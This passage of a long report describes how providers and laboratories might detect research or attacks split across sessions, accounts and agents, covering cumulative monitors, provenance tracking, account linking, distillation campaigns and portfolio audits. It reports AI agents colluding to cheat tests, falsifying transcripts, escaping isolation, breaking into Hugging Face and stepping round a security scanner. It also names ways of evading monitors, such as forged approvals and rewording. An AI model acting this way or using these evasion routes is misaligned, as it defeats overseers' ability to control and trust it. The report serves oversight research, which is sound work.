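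Some attackers addressed the second model directly by putting forged approvals and fake monitor results in the text it would read. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation.

### The gain against ordinary jailbreaks

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, although nobody had designed it to. Jailbreaks don't split the harmful request into fragments, but people who write them seldom succeed at the first attempt. They adjust the wording and try again, often under a new identity, and their attempts collect in the same clusters. The second model then receives a series of variations on one request.

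The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material built up in other sessions, which supports this explanation. More material within the same conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens.

A campaign to assemble a research method may not leave such a trail. If each component looks harmless, the assistant provides it on the first request and the user has no reason to try again. The trail would appear only if the assistant refused some requests, for example after a laboratory started restricting component E.

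### When the instances belong to one research system

A laboratory that runs its own research agents has better information than a provider with thousands of unknown customers, because it knows which instances belong together and can read all their records. Pramod and colleagues point out that an organisation that controls every agent can put all the records in chronological order and treat them as a single transcript. A monitor can then look for a split task as it would within one conversation.

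They also suggest where to look first. If a coordinating agent sends each part of a task to a different helper, its record contains all the parts. The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had a suitable structure, with one lead agent and 999 helpers. According to Martin, all requests to their shared database and code repository passed through one gateway, and a monitor later reviewed every action the team took.

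Organisations can search very large collections of such records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had reached the open internet during a test. A first scan looked for signs such as web addresses and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four incidents. The method depended on signs that a simple scan can detect, such as the addresses that internet access leaves in the text. The components of a forbidden training method may contain no such signs.

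Pooling the records can reveal patterns that are too weak to notice in any one part of a system. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary support service run by 45 agents, which pass some cases around in a loop. The general support team passes on 13% of its cases instead of the usual 12%, and the specialists pass on 19% instead of 18%, so neither team's monitor reports anything. The combined records show that only 67% of cases are resolved by a single agent, rather than the expected 85%.

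Several monitors that talk to each other may not adequately replace one monitor with all the records. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, with the decisive facts split among the agents. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The test used ordinary decisions, such as whom to hire, so applying the result to monitors is an inference.

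### Honest teamwork looks the same

Full records do not solve the harder problem that good research teams also divide their work. In the Fermat project, the lead had instructions to split the problem into parts and assign them to helpers. The coordinator in the simulated cyberattack did the same. Specialisation isn't a warning sign either. When Anthropic let 45 agents search for software flaws together, they built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of search without being assigned roles.

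A laboratory can, however, compare the coordinator's notes with the instructions it gives to helpers. An honest coordinator may leave the overall purpose out of those instructions to save space, but one that writes one purpose in its notes and tells the helpers another needs investigation. A provider can't make this comparison when the coordinator runs on somebody else's computer.

Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of a common plan, because copies of one model tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branches the same name. A judge could mistake this for coordination if it counts each matching session as separate evidence, when all 18 together may amount to little more than one piece.

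A laboratory that monitors only the coordinators it appointed can miss others. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages and worked together on ways to cheat a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that one agent had become a coordinator without any human appointing it. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator.

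The same investigation found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, so a laboratory needs to record tool calls and messages outside the agents' machines. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had deliberately switched its monitors off for those evaluations, so the incident did not test live monitoring.

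### Overseers and outcome screens

Competition authorities have long had to distinguish businesses that secretly agree to act together from those that merely behave alike. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, apply the authorities' methods to groups of AI agents. One of their proposals is an overseer agent that watches the others, learns to recognise suspicious coordination and can slow them down or call in a human. It does not share in the rewards of the agents it watches. Anderson adds that a monitor should preferably come from a different model family, since copies of one model may fail in the same way at the same time.

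An overseer needs to watch what agents achieve as well as what they write to each other, because agents can coordinate without direct messages. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, each agent was supposed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

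An outcome screen would look for the matching prices themselves. Regulators already use such screens on bids for public contracts and electricity. *Colosseum* (2026) applies a similar approach to groups of AI agents that are supposed to cooperate. It uses regret, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best available one, to measure how far a few agents pursue an unintended objective at the expense of the group's shared one. Most other collusion detectors also rely on outputs or behaviour, according to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), which instead compares the agents' internal activity. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) also uses internal activity, combining scores from each agent into one risk value for the group.

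These screens are less suited to detecting forbidden research than price-fixing. A group that fixes prices departs from what competitors would normally do. But if a laboratory asks its agents to make training cheaper, and the forbidden method does that, agents that assemble it are pursuing the shared objective, and their regret could be zero. The laboratory would have to screen for the restricted result itself, such as a training run that is more efficient than the approved methods could make it. That would usually reveal the method only after the agents had assembled it.

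Idowu and colleagues also recommend audits, some triggered by suspicion and others at random, so that agents can't predict when to behave well. An auditor could replay part of a project with one communication channel removed. If the components no longer fit together, the agents were probably coordinating through that channel. If they still fit, shared training or similar instructions may explain why, and the auditor would have to vary those next. Even a clear result may not show which agent was responsible. Idowu and colleagues consider this problem unsolved, along with the question of where useful cooperation ends and collusion begins.

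### Fragments from different disciplines

The online monitor works because the fragments of a cyberattack resemble each other. Brown and colleagues argue that the fragments share subtle features because they serve the same objective. In their examples, the helpers also work on the same file or program, so its name appears in request after request. This repetition may explain part of the similarity, and that explanation fits the finding that rewording could make a campaign's requests look unrelated.

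Research fragments can be much further apart. Suppose A is a statistical formula, B is a way of scheduling work on computer chips and C is a questionnaire for human raters. Their embeddings would probably be closer to other statistics, engineering and survey questions than to each other, so the monitor would place them in three distant clusters, and searching neighbouring clusters would not connect them. The operator could lower the routing threshold until A, B and C shared a cluster, but that cluster would also contain a large part of all technical work.

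The second model might well recognise the connection if it saw the three fragments together. Anderson remarks that current models rarely connect findings from different fields unprompted, even when they have the knowledge and can follow the connection when asked. The hard part is choosing what to show the model. A large laboratory could perhaps check all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 clusters, but there are more than 8 trillion groups of five.

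A capability inventory can narrow the choice if the laboratory already knows the components, because a list can link A and B even if they have little in common. For an unknown method, the laboratory could ask a model to describe the possible uses of each output, then compare those descriptions instead of the outputs. Components from different fields might then look similar because each could make training cheaper. Nobody has tested this on AI research, and the description of a component with many uses could easily omit the important one.

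Comparing requests by meaning is therefore a reasonable way to find several accounts working on one narrow technical problem, provided that the requests look at least a little suspicious, but a poor way to find a result that combines several disciplines. Fragments of the same project may still share other features, such as a dataset, a code file or the person who pays for the accounts.

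## Linking sessions, accounts and files to one source

Every cumulative record depends on links between sessions, such as a shared account, credit card or file. A capability inventory can show that somebody has four of the five components only if the monitor knows the four sessions belong to the same entity.

A monitor misses a campaign if it treats one user as several, and it can mistake ordinary work for a campaign if it treats several honest people as one user. Suppose an honest researcher has a 1% chance of obtaining each of five components in any session. After 30 sessions, the chance that the researcher holds all five is only 0.1%. If the monitor merges twelve such researchers into one record, that record covers 360 sessions and has an 87% chance of containing all five.

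### What connects one account to another

| Link | Why honest people may share it | How a dishonest user can split it |
|---|---|---|
| User ID | Colleagues use one login | Open more accounts |
| Organisation | Everyone at a university or company belongs to it | Register several organisations |
| Payment method | A department has one card | Use virtual or stolen cards |
| Device | A laboratory has shared machines | Rent or buy more machines |
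| Network address | A whole office or private network appears as one address | Send traffic through other people's connections |
| Agent credential (a key that software presents to the provider) | One product uses the same key for all its customers | Use a different key for each agent, or a stolen one |

A stolen key is especially misleading. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took AI keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that identified users by their keys would have attributed those attacks to the key's owner.

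Even a correct link can be uninformative. In the same report, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for military drones, but eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work.

Several weak links can add up to a strong one. Suppose that one pair of accounts in 10,000 has the same owner, and that a shared network address is 500 times as common among those pairs as among unrelated ones. The shared address raises the probability of a common owner from 0.01% to about 5%. If the two accounts also start and stop work at the same moments, and this is 100 times as common among pairs with one owner, the probability rises to 83%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

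The calculation assumes the two signals are independent. Colleagues in one office share an address and keep similar hours, so for them the formula greatly overstates how much the timing adds. Links can also form chains. If one account shares a card with a second, and the second shares an address with a third, a simple program puts all three in one group, and a few more links can bring in an entire office. A provider could reduce this risk by requiring two independent links before merging records.

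### Following data from one file to the next

Inside a research system, files can connect sessions that have no other link. The provenance of a piece of data or code is a record of where it came from and what was made from it. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses provenance to decide whether an agent may carry out an action.

One example is a maintenance guide that tells an agent to read a "deployment check" value from a file and put it in a public internet record. Both steps are routine, but the value is a secret key, and an outsider can read the record. The copied value is the only evidence that connects the two steps.

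AGATE keeps track of such values in three stages:

1. When the agent reads a file, a web page or the output of a command, AGATE stores the location and a set of fingerprints, which are short codes computed from 12-character pieces of the text. It notes the source and the session.
2. When the agent writes a file, AGATE records the new file's location and content as the agent's own work, so it can relate a later command to that file.
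3. When the agent proposes to send data outside its workspace or write to a protected file, AGATE compares the data with the stored fingerprints and locations. It refuses if the operator's rules forbid that source to reach that destination.

AGATE separately checks who authorised the action. It accepts only approvals recorded by the software running the agent, so a statement in a document that the user has approved something doesn't count. Each approval covers one exact request and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. No language model takes part in these decisions, so an attacker can't change them with persuasive text.

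The experiments included twelve scenarios with simulated business tools, such as one for refunds, and in each the researchers watched for a particular call by the agent. The agent made that call in two scenarios on a platform where AGATE could block actions, and in all twelve on a platform where AGATE could only record them. The platforms also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference AGATE caused.

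One of the two calls was legitimate, but the other revealed a weakness. AGATE refused a request because its data matched a protected source. The agent then rewrote the parameters, and a later call to the simulated tool for permanently deleting mail got through.

The check also interfered with honest work. AGATE issued eight refusals across six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Five stopped legitimate reuse of text, and two came from confusion over file names. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

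They also want the verdict to stay the same however an attacker divides the work into steps or sessions, but they have not yet tested this. The size of the memory is one obstacle. The version they tested holds 20,000 fingerprints, takes up to 512 from each item and discards the oldest first, so about forty long files are enough to push out the first one.

For AI research, rewriting is probably the bigger problem, because a research idea, unlike a stolen password, is still useful when reworded. An agent that reads component A and writes new code based on it may leave no matching text. A laboratory could instead treat everything an agent has read in a session as a possible source of everything it writes afterwards. That would catch rewritten ideas, but if an agent read fifty papers before writing one file, the file would have fifty possible sources. After a few rounds of reading and writing,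 most of the laboratory's files would trace back to most of the others.

Provenance records may be more useful to an investigator who already has a suspicion. AGATE builds a graph of what each agent read, wrote and ran. In the scenarios with a known sequence of stages, the graph contained 334 of 376 expected stages on one platform and 328 on the other. The graph can have gaps that nobody notices. In an earlier deployment, one action took effect about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, and the system recorded nothing.

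### Tracing an agent to its owner

A provenance record covers only the operator's own system. Someone outside that system who is dealing with a harmful agent can see what the agent does but not which account is paying for it. The AI provider has the account and the model's inputs but can't see what the agent does in the world. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the OpenAI agent that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face was reconstructing the attack while OpenAI separately investigated odd behaviour in one of its tests. Neither could identify the source until the two investigations connected.

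In the proposed method, an authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants a signal by putting distinctive content where the agent will read it, and notes the time. The provider then searches its logs around that time for sessions that received the content. Only the provider sees the logs, and it returns a ranked list of matches.

The signal can be a unique string, such as an invented reference number. This works well if the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, but a program that rewords all incoming text will destroy the string. For owners who are trying to hide, the investigator plants a secret combination of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking. Each property is common, but few sessions in a short period will have the same combination. An agent that ignores these properties loses information it needs for its task.

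The following results are for five planted properties. The provider counted a session as a match if it found at least four of them, or three for conversations.

| Material | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

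In the targeted rewriting, the evader knew every property the investigator might use but not which five the investigator had chosen. The investigator's method still worked well on web pages, because they repeat the same information in many places, but it mostly failed on conversations.

False matches matter because a provider has many sessions open at once. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search period, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false matches. With nine planted properties and a threshold of six, the rate falls to 0.2%, or 20 false matches, and the provider still finds 79% of the marked conversations. An evader could defeat this version by discarding every conversation that contains six or more properties from the full list, but would also discard 84% of ordinary conversations.

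The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method also requires a provider that keeps logs and a place where the agent is sure to read the planted content. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose owners run the model on their own machines. Even a correct match identifies only the account that called the model, and that account may belong to a reseller or to the victim of a theft.

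A similar technique might link the accounts behind a campaign, although nobody has tested this. Someone who collects components through five accounts must eventually combine them. If an answer given to one account later appears in another account's request, the provider has evidence that the two are connected, even if the components come from different disciplines. The provider would not have this evidence if the person combined the components on a private computer or reworded them first.

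### How companies have joined the evidence

In practice, investigators have relied on many signals at once. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the spying campaign that an outside program had divided into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity, then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, too fast for a human. Request speed would be a poor signal in a laboratory, where honest research agents also work at machine speed.

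Distillation (training one model on another model's outputs) leaves more evidence because it needs so many answers. Developers routinely distil their own models, but a competitor can use the same method to copy a model's abilities without permission, even if each answer is harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis. One such prompt is not suspicious, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

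That report attributes more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Different evidence gave each of them away:

- DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times.
- Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise, but data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
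- MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The September 2026 report contains larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | over 3,500 on the busiest day |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
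| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | not given |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 |

These are one company's findings about its competitors, and outsiders can't check them against the logs. They still show why a limit on each account would not be enough. Moonshot's ten-day operation sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account, which is about what an ordinary customer might send. By contrast, Alibaba's traffic averaged more than 800 exchanges per account on its busiest day.

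Bans alone had limited effect. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies were buying access from the same resellers. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind the traffic before it acts, so it can close all the accounts together.

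Resellers cause both kinds of linking error by spreading one customer over thousands of accounts and by putting unrelated customers into the same account. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with other people's requests. In a biology case from the September report, a single account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them drafted a complete grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. An inventory for that account would have wrongly described all these customers as one person. The account's connection to an already banned group of accounts, through shared network infrastructure, was more informative than its content.

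Another biology investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier that checks individual requests blocked a grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced it to a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Step-level checks and cumulative monitoring can therefore support each other, since one blocked request can show investigators where to start, though components A to E might never produce such a lead.

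Some of these cases involved AI research. By Anthropic's account, Alibaba also used Claude to build training environments and to study new model designs. But Alibaba broke the rules by using Claude at all, which an investigator can establish from accounts and payments. To enforce a ban on a particular research result, a laboratory must also understand the work.

### Work that no single company sees

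A user can divide a project among AI providers as easily as among accounts. The virology platform sent Claude the requests that Claude would answer and used a competitor's model for those Claude would refuse. Each provider therefore had records of only part of the work, and Anthropic's records covered the part that looked harmless. Zhipu collected answers from another American company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them.

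Some providers also agree not to keep the content of certain customers' requests. The virology platform went through such a service. A provider could still keep an inventory for such a customer, but without the evidence behind each mark. (Privacy and retention rules limit what providers may keep in any case.)

In other cases, the company that wants the answers never contacts the provider. SenseTime, another Chinese company, paid data vendors for records of other people's conversations with Claude. Those people may have been honest customers who knew nothing about the sale, so linking their accounts would not have revealed the buyer.

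Providers could fill some of these gaps by sharing information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun to exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists what they could usefully share, including details of suspicious accounts, network origins and hashed prompts. A hashed prompt is a fingerprint that lets two companies find out that they received the same text without showing it to each other. Like AGATE's fingerprints, it fails if the user changes the wording. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposes a centre for combining information about AI threats.

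Competition law complicates this, because rivals that exchange information may be accused of collusion. According to Just Security, the Forum's director testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would protect companies that work together in good faith on listed risks, including AI that becomes much harder to oversee or switch off, and AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other listed risks. People who helped develop the proposal wrote the Just Security article, so it is advocacy for the bill.

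The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of competition experts, most of whom opposed a special antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for rules that restrict competition. The Chamber asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities, which restrict competition more directly than a shared list of stolen cards does. The objection would apply more strongly to a shared capability inventory than to a card list, because the inventory would show each company what its rivals' customers were researching. Sharing also spreads mistakes, since if one provider wrongly links a person to a campaign, that person could lose access to all the providers.

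Identity checks would make new accounts harder to open, which matters because the operator of the virology platform regained access within days of being banned and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Anthropic can already require verification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. But a reseller can pay real people to pass the checks, and five colleagues with genuine passports can still divide a project between them. Honest users would also have to give up their anonymity. A verified identity also does not show what someone intends to do. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm.

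Neither measure covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. One group in the September report that was building targeting software ran a model on its own network alongside Claude. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber abilities in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. If the gap in AI research is similar, a user who is refused component E by a provider might have to wait only a few months for an open-weight model that can produce it.

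A laboratory can prevent its research agents from quietly obtaining the missing component from an outside model by running them without internet access or inspecting everything they send out. This works only if the isolation holds and the laboratory also records the models its staff run on other machines.

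## Auditing a whole research programme

A portfolio audit reviews all the projects in a research programme together and compares what they have produced, regardless of who produced it. It can detect when five honest projects in one laboratory have each developed one component of a restricted result and shared nothing, a case where records of accounts and files are little help. No AI developer appears to have published an audit of this kind for restricted results, but most of its steps have precedents in AI safety, nuclear inspection or biology.

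### The steps of an audit

Suppose a laboratory has 200 projects, run partly by people and partly by agents. It wants to know whether they have together come close to the fictional training method with components A to E. An audit could proceed as follows:

1. Every project registers its purpose, its leader and the outputs it expects.
2. The auditors collect experiment logs and computing records.
3. They draw a graph of which outputs feed which projects.
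4. They compare all the outputs with the list of restricted results.
5. They question the researchers and agents involved.
6. They recommend which work should stop, and somebody with authority decides.

Auditors can check the register against the computing records. If the laboratory's chips ran for 100,000 hours last month and the registered projects account for 92,000, the auditors need an explanation for the other 8,000. This comparison would reveal an agent's unregistered side project if it used a lot of computing time, but not if it needed only a few hours.

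In the graph, an arrow runs from each output to every project that uses it. File provenance supplies many of the arrows. If project 77 uses A from one project and B from another, auditors can see that two components are already together in one project. But five projects that share nothing have no arrows between them, so auditors who only followed arrows would miss the case that most needs an audit. Auditors therefore have to pool all the outputs before checking them against the component list. They can then use the arrows to judge how close anyone is to combining the components.

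The pool may well contain all five components by coincidence, but an audit can tolerate more false alarms than an automatic monitor because auditors ask questions about a match before deciding whether to refuse.

The auditors' questions can reveal the secret. If auditors ask five project leaders about A, B, C, D and E, anyone who compares notes learns that the five belong together. The remedy, as in simulatable auditing of databases, is to ask questions that don't depend on the secret. The auditors could ask every project leader what people could do with the project's outputs that they couldn't do before, and who else has asked for those outputs. They would need to check an agent's answers against logs that the agent can't edit.

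If A to D exist and E is unfinished, the laboratory can stop E. If all five exist, it can only restrict who may combine them. Either way, the decision may set back a team that has done nothing wrong, so the people who make it should not be running a competing project.

| Step | Established practice | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Register | States declare nuclear research, and US biologists report certain experiments | A register of every AI project and its purpose |
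| Collect records | At least one AI developer tracks its research jobs centrally | Matching every job to a registered purpose |
| Draw the graph | Software maps the files that agents share within one run | A map across many projects |
| Compare | Nuclear inspectors look for every plausible route to weapons material | Checking a laboratory's pooled outputs against a restricted list |
| Question | Nuclear inspectors and outside AI assessors talk to staff | Questioning agents about how their work fits with other projects |
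| Stop | AI developers pause training runs and hold back models | Stopping a harmless project because of what other projects contain |

### Why a random sample misses the combination

Reading 200 projects closely takes a lot of work, so a laboratory might prefer to sample them. A sample could miss a problem, though, because each component is harmless by itself and the auditors need to see several at once. Sampling works in financial auditing because a false invoice is usually false regardless of the others.

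Suppose A to E lie in five projects and the auditors select each project independently with probability *p*. The chance that they see at least three components is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The table gives this and related figures for three sampling rates.

| Components in the sample | 20% sampled | 50% sampled | 75% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 67% | 97% | 99.9% |
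| At least two | 26% | 81% | 98% |
| At least three | 6% | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 0.03% | 3% | 24% |

Auditors who read 20% of the laboratory's projects will probably see a component but almost certainly won't see enough of them to suspect anything. They would have to read three quarters of the projects to have a 90% chance of finding three components.

Repeating the audit helps if the auditors remember what they found. Suppose they draw a fresh 20% sample every quarter, and all five components exist throughout the year. If they start from nothing each time, the chance that any of the four samples contains at least three components is 21%. If they keep a cumulative record, the chance that the record contains at least three by the end of the year is 67%.

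They could also sample 20% of the projects and then follow the arrows outwards. If arrows connect all five components, finding one leads to the rest, so the chance of finding all five rises from 0.03% to 67%. The chance stays at 0.03% if no arrows connect them.

A better use of sampling is to test the register. The auditors could read a short description of every project, then examine 40 of the 200 projects in depth to check their descriptions. If 20 of the 200 descriptions were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 99% of the time. The auditors would then know that they can't rely on the register, but they wouldn't know which other entries were false.

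### Reading one very long run

A single project can also be too long for an auditor to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for this problem, which the UK AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs. The software arranges a run on one timeline, numbered by the lead agent's outputs, and links every entry to the original record.

Two kinds of scanner fill in the timeline. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as when the lead agent launched a subagent, without using a language model. Judged scanners use a language model to label the agent's work with categories the reviewer defined in advance.

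In the case study, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent did AI research from a brief based on an unpublished human paper and had to produce its own paper. The task was to detect when a change in the incoming data is making a model less accurate. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and launched subagents 79 times. Subagents generated 89% of the run's roughly 13 million tokens, so an auditor who read only the lead agent's record would have missed most of the work.

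Very little of the recorded work went into generating ideas. The judge labelled 56 of the lead agent's 580 outputs as reflecting, 27 as interpreting evidence and only two as hypothesising. In a separate breakdown, which gives a higher total of 14.5 million tokens, the agent used 7.8 million to review its own paper, 2.9 million to write it and about 22,000 to generate ideas for a solution.

Pilditch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the scanner may have missed some because it gives each output only one main label. In either case, auditors could miss the decisive step in a restricted method, because it could also take up just 0.15% of a run while most of the text concerns the wording of a paper. A random 20% sample of the lead agent's outputs would have only a 36% chance of including at least one of the two labelled as hypothesising.

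Another scanner traced how the agents shared files. It found 922 cases, across 131 sessions, in which one session read a file that another had written. Two thirds of these cases involved the folder that held the paper. Together, the cases form the graph from the third step of an audit, for a single project. But the graph has large gaps. The software missed some commands and direct messages, and the purpose of 558 cases remained unclear. Opening a file also doesn't prove that an agent used its contents.

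The finished paper did not reliably show where its ideas came from. Pilditch and colleagues looked up its 46 references in public registries and could not confirm 18 of them, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper. A missing entry gives an auditor more to check, but it does not prove that the agent invented the reference.

The judge labelled every output five times and gave the same research label each time for 82% of them. There were no human labels for comparison, so this figure measures the judge's consistency but not its accuracy. The case study also covers only one run, so it can't show how agents usually do research.

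An auditor could define components A to E as categories and have Transect search for them. Nobody has reported trying this. The scanner would need to allow several labels for each output. Otherwise, if an agent came across A while fixing a fault, the scanner might label the discovery only as debugging.

### What laboratories review now

AI laboratories currently review mostly models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's development into the stages of research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards.

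OpenAI uses different evidence at each stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet depend on a model's good behaviour. Before employees use a model, the company tests how it behaves and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, because the versions they use can reach the internet, internal messages and source code. For public release, it adds tests, some of them run by outsiders.

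Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. A portfolio audit could use the same arrangement, provided the advisory group can see every project's work.

A forbidden training method might never reach one of these reviews. Five projects could develop A to E and leave the results in internal notes without moving any model past the research stage. OpenAI also rates how much its models could contribute to AI self-improvement, and EconoTimes reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is in the High tier. An audit would examine the work that the laboratory's projects have already done, which this rating of a model's abilities doesn't cover.

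Safety cases could fill part of this gap. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are not yet established practice.

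A safety case for a whole programme might claim that no combination of its outputs amounts to a restricted result. To support this, the laboratory would have to show that the register is complete, that reviewers recognise the components and, hardest to defend, that the list covers every route to the result.

OpenAI already has much of what is needed to collect records and stop work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs in which a model generates output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision. The system could give an auditor a list of jobs, but someone would still need to add the purpose of each one. The list might also omit small experiments that never call a language model.

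The decision itself can take much longer. On September 20, an agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitor noticed within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. Under a rule in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff should pause a job if they cannot rule out a critical security breach within 30 minutes, though OpenAI may not have classed this alert as critical. Deciding whether five research projects together amount to a forbidden method would probably take longer, because a breach of isolation is a fairly clear event.

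The monitors described in the same document check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Honest work on A to E involves none of these. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes a model that took a series of acceptable-looking steps to get around a security scanner. The company paused internal use of the model and added monitoring of whole trajectories, based on the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" A portfolio audit would apply the same question to several sequences at once.

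The law also concentrates on models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules, covers models released to outsiders and, for some risks, models used internally. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that rules built around individual models or systems will probably miss risks that arise when agents act in the world, and that occasional inspections don't adequately equip regulators to oversee agents.

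### Outside assessors inside a laboratory

A laboratory that audits itself has an incentive not to find problems, but outsiders have usually tested only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

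In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreed procedures allow for discussions with employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine oversight of themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

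OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but concludes that it falls short of the promise. Restricted access matters particularly for a portfolio audit, because an assessor who can see only four of the five projects may find nothing unusual in any of them.

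The pilot covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so a check of combined research results would have to be added to it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a suitable format, in which developers make specific safety claims and outsiders try to verify or disprove them. For example, a developer could claim that the register includes every project, and an assessor could disprove this by finding one job that belongs to no registered project.

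### What nuclear inspectors learned

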